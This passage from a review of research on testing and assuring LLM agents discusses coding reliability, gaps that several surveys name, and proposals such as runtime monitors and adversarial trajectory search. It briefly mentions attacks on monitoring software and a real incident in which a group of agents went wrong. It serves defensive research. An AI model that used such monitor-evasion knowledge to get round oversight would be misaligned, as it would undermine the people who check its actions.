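A cell can be empty because of how papers were coded, even when the work exists. Under the coding rules, a paper whose main output is an assurance case counts as regulatory, whatever the case is about. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the zero for behaviour. It probably also helps explain the zero for multi-agent work. For example, one of the 262 papers builds interlocking safety cases for drones in shared airspace, and Mirto and colleagues discuss it with the regulatory work.

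The regulatory share of the papers falls from 13.4% to 3.9% without the 110 papers found only in IEEE Xplore, an engineering library. The query for that library included words such as "governance", "compliance" and "safety case", while the query for the other databases did not. The IEEE query may have inflated the share, or the other query may have missed regulatory papers, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how much regulatory work exists.

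The temporal count stays small under more of these checks. A second reviewer, who labelled all 262 papers independently, put 10 in the temporal category, and the count was 15 after disagreements were settled. Excluding the papers found only in IEEE Xplore leaves six, tied with regulatory work for the fewest. None of the eight assurance cases in the temporal column is among those six. Much of the engineering work concerns other autonomous systems, so the number of temporal papers about language-model agents could be well below 14.

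Researchers have continued to publish temporal papers, but only a few, while the rest of the field has grown quickly. Seven temporal papers appeared before 2025 and seven afterwards, while the number of behavioural papers rose from 14 to 91.

Screening is harder to check because nobody checked the rejected records again, so the number of wrongly excluded papers is unknown. Both searching and screening can give different results when repeated. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their own search four months later, it returned only 13 of their original 38 studies. Three reviewers then screened the results, and all three, including the one who had originally accepted the studies, rejected three of those 13.

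Errors like these could easily change a count of 14 to 10 or 20. But the reviewer would have had to miss about 90 papers on temporal work, a subject that was in the search terms, for it to equal behavioural work. It is therefore safe to conclude that benchmarks dominate and that few papers study validity after change. The exact regulatory share and the empty cells are much less reliable.

### Work since March 2026

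The search window closed eight months ago. The collection includes 58 papers from January to March 2026. If that pace continued, about 150 more eligible papers appeared by the end of November.

Some later work addresses the thin areas. Zhang and Esposito's study of drift in an interviewing agent provides evidence of behavior over time, which was scarce. METR's investigation of the July incident at OpenAI adds evidence about groups of agents from a real event, and Epoch AI's hand-graded rounds add evidence from real work.

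None of these provides an assurance case for interacting agents. The METR investigation also came after an accident, so it can show how a group of agents went wrong but not how well a test would have predicted the accident.

### Gaps that several surveys name

Other surveys approach agent testing from different directions. Mohammadi and colleagues, who work at the software company SAP, pay particular attention to agents inside large businesses. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, cover benchmarks and developers' tools. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, review 180 studies of trust, risk and security management in groups of agents. The main gaps they name overlap with those from the mapping study and the review of enforcement:

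| Gap | Named by |
|---|---|
| Tests in realistic settings | Mirto and colleagues, Dantas and colleagues, Mohammadi and colleagues, Raza and colleagues |
| The cost of agents or of checking them | Mirto and colleagues, Dantas and colleagues, Mohammadi and colleagues, Yehudai and colleagues |
| Safety and robustness, including against attackers who adapt | Dantas and colleagues, Raza and colleagues, Yehudai and colleagues |
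| A common test that covers several qualities at once | Dantas and colleagues, Mohammadi and colleagues, Raza and colleagues |
| Scoring of individual steps | Mirto and colleagues, Yehudai and colleagues |
| Guarantees about groups of agents | Mirto and colleagues, Dantas and colleagues |
| Showing that an agent complies with policy and law | Mirto and colleagues, Mohammadi and colleagues |

Raza and colleagues found that researchers had tried most safety controls only in laboratories or on narrow tasks. Their search ended in May 2025, so this may be less true now. Mohammadi and colleagues add that business agents run continuously, while most benchmarks consist of short episodes. A shop might test 500 separate refunds without learning how its agent behaves in its third month of work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, from June 2026, also lists ambiguous goals and changing requirements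 among the conditions that benchmarks leave out, which suggests that the problem has persisted since the older surveys.

A team comparing two enforcement systems would seldom find the cost and delay figures it needs. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of agents that do security work, found that 32% of papers report cost or token use, but only 3% report the overhead of safety measures. Dantas and colleagues found that only one of six enforcement systems gave a figure for its delay. Their count is slightly too low, because Kamath and colleagues do report how long tasks take with and without Agent-C.

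Step-by-step scoring is also scarce. Only 1% of the papers in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* measure the accuracy of tool calls. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 44 agent benchmarks by whether they score single turns, milestones or whole runs, and reports a severe shortage of benchmarks that score anything finer than whole runs. This set is small and leaves out safety benchmarks, but it is separate evidence of the same gap.

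The surveys say that testing against attacks needs more than longer lists of harmful requests. Raza and colleagues point out that attackers will adapt as defences improve. Dantas and colleagues found that researchers don't systematically attack the checking software, from the written rule through to the monitor. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) calls for safety tests that consider intent and context as well as whether a model refuses.

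Agreement among surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because the surveys draw on many of the same papers and on each other. Mirto and colleagues, for instance, used the survey by Yehudai and colleagues as a starting point for their citation search. The gaps in cost reporting and step-by-step scoring are the best supported, since separate counts of papers back them up.

Guarantees about groups of agents are scarce partly because they are hard to compute. Dantas and colleagues explain that, for a common kind of temporal logic, the time needed to check one agent's model grows only polynomially with the model's size. For several agents running at once, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and all known methods can take exponentially longer as agents are added. Determining what a group could achieve by working together is harder still. If agents remember everything they have observed but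 can't see each other's internal state, no program can answer every such question.

The two multi-agent studies in the review avoid this difficulty by treating the group of agents as a single machine. Dantas and colleagues also point to two newer tools. One checks what groups of agents can achieve strategically, and the other detects errors caused by agents acting at the same time, such as two agents refunding the same kettle. The difficulty doesn't arise for a proof about the payment gate alone.

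### Gaps that one survey names

When only one survey reports a gap, the gap may be minor, or the other authors may not have looked for it. Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, point to access that depends on a user's role. If a warehouse worker and a finance manager ask a company's agent the same question, the right answers may differ because the two are allowed to see different records. A benchmark with only one kind of user can't test this. The problem is probably common in businesses, which would explain why researchers at a business-software company noticed it.

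Dantas and colleagues add two problems that matter mainly to people who use formal rules: translating written policies into logic without changing their meaning, and finding a safe alternative plan after a monitor blocks a step. Raza and colleagues note that good controls need engineers, security specialists, lawyers and ethicists, and that many organisations don't have them all.

Only Mirto and colleagues make validity after change a main category. They compared their study with 15 other surveys and found just one, on leaked benchmark data, that treated time as a primary concern. Mohammadi and colleagues mention that short tests miss performance drift, but as part of the problem of long tasks. This gap deserves more attention than the literature gives it, because there is some evidence that it also exists in practice. A review of 49 healthcare agents, which Mirto and colleagues cite, found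 that almost none could detect drift.

### Four proposed directions

Mirto and colleagues propose four lines of research:

1. Specifications for bounded autonomy would state, in a form that software can read, what an agent may do, must do and must not do, without fixing every step. Developers could turn the same specification into tests, monitors and claims for an assurance case.
2. Adversarial trajectory generation would search for rare failures that need several things to go wrong together, such as an outdated memory, a slow tool and a misleading message. It would save short examples that testers can replay.
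3. Temporal runtime monitoring would connect each kind of change to a response. A new tool format might trigger a retest, while conflicting instructions from two agents might stop a run.
4. Human oversight and evidence legibility would give staff a usable way to intervene and auditors a record they can follow. These need separate designs, because a complete log is little use to someone with ten seconds to stop a payment.

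The last three proposals start from cells in the table that hold few papers: four temporal papers with benchmarks, one with a physical process, and six regulatory papers with monitors. A low count is a weak reason by itself, since a benchmark of long tasks filed under behaviour isn't counted among the four. The third proposal has better support from outside the table, including the interviewing agent whose largest change in score matched no logged update.

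Researchers have begun work on the first two. Xiao and colleagues address the first with contracts that serve as both monitors and graders, and Paduraru and colleagues address the second with a search for small disturbances, though this search is still untested.

The third proposal also raises the question of whether defences against attack interfere with safe behaviour during a fault, which Mirto and colleagues leave open. For example, if a refund agent finds a suspicious order note while a payment is pending, a security rule might shut the agent down before it has checked whether the money was sent.
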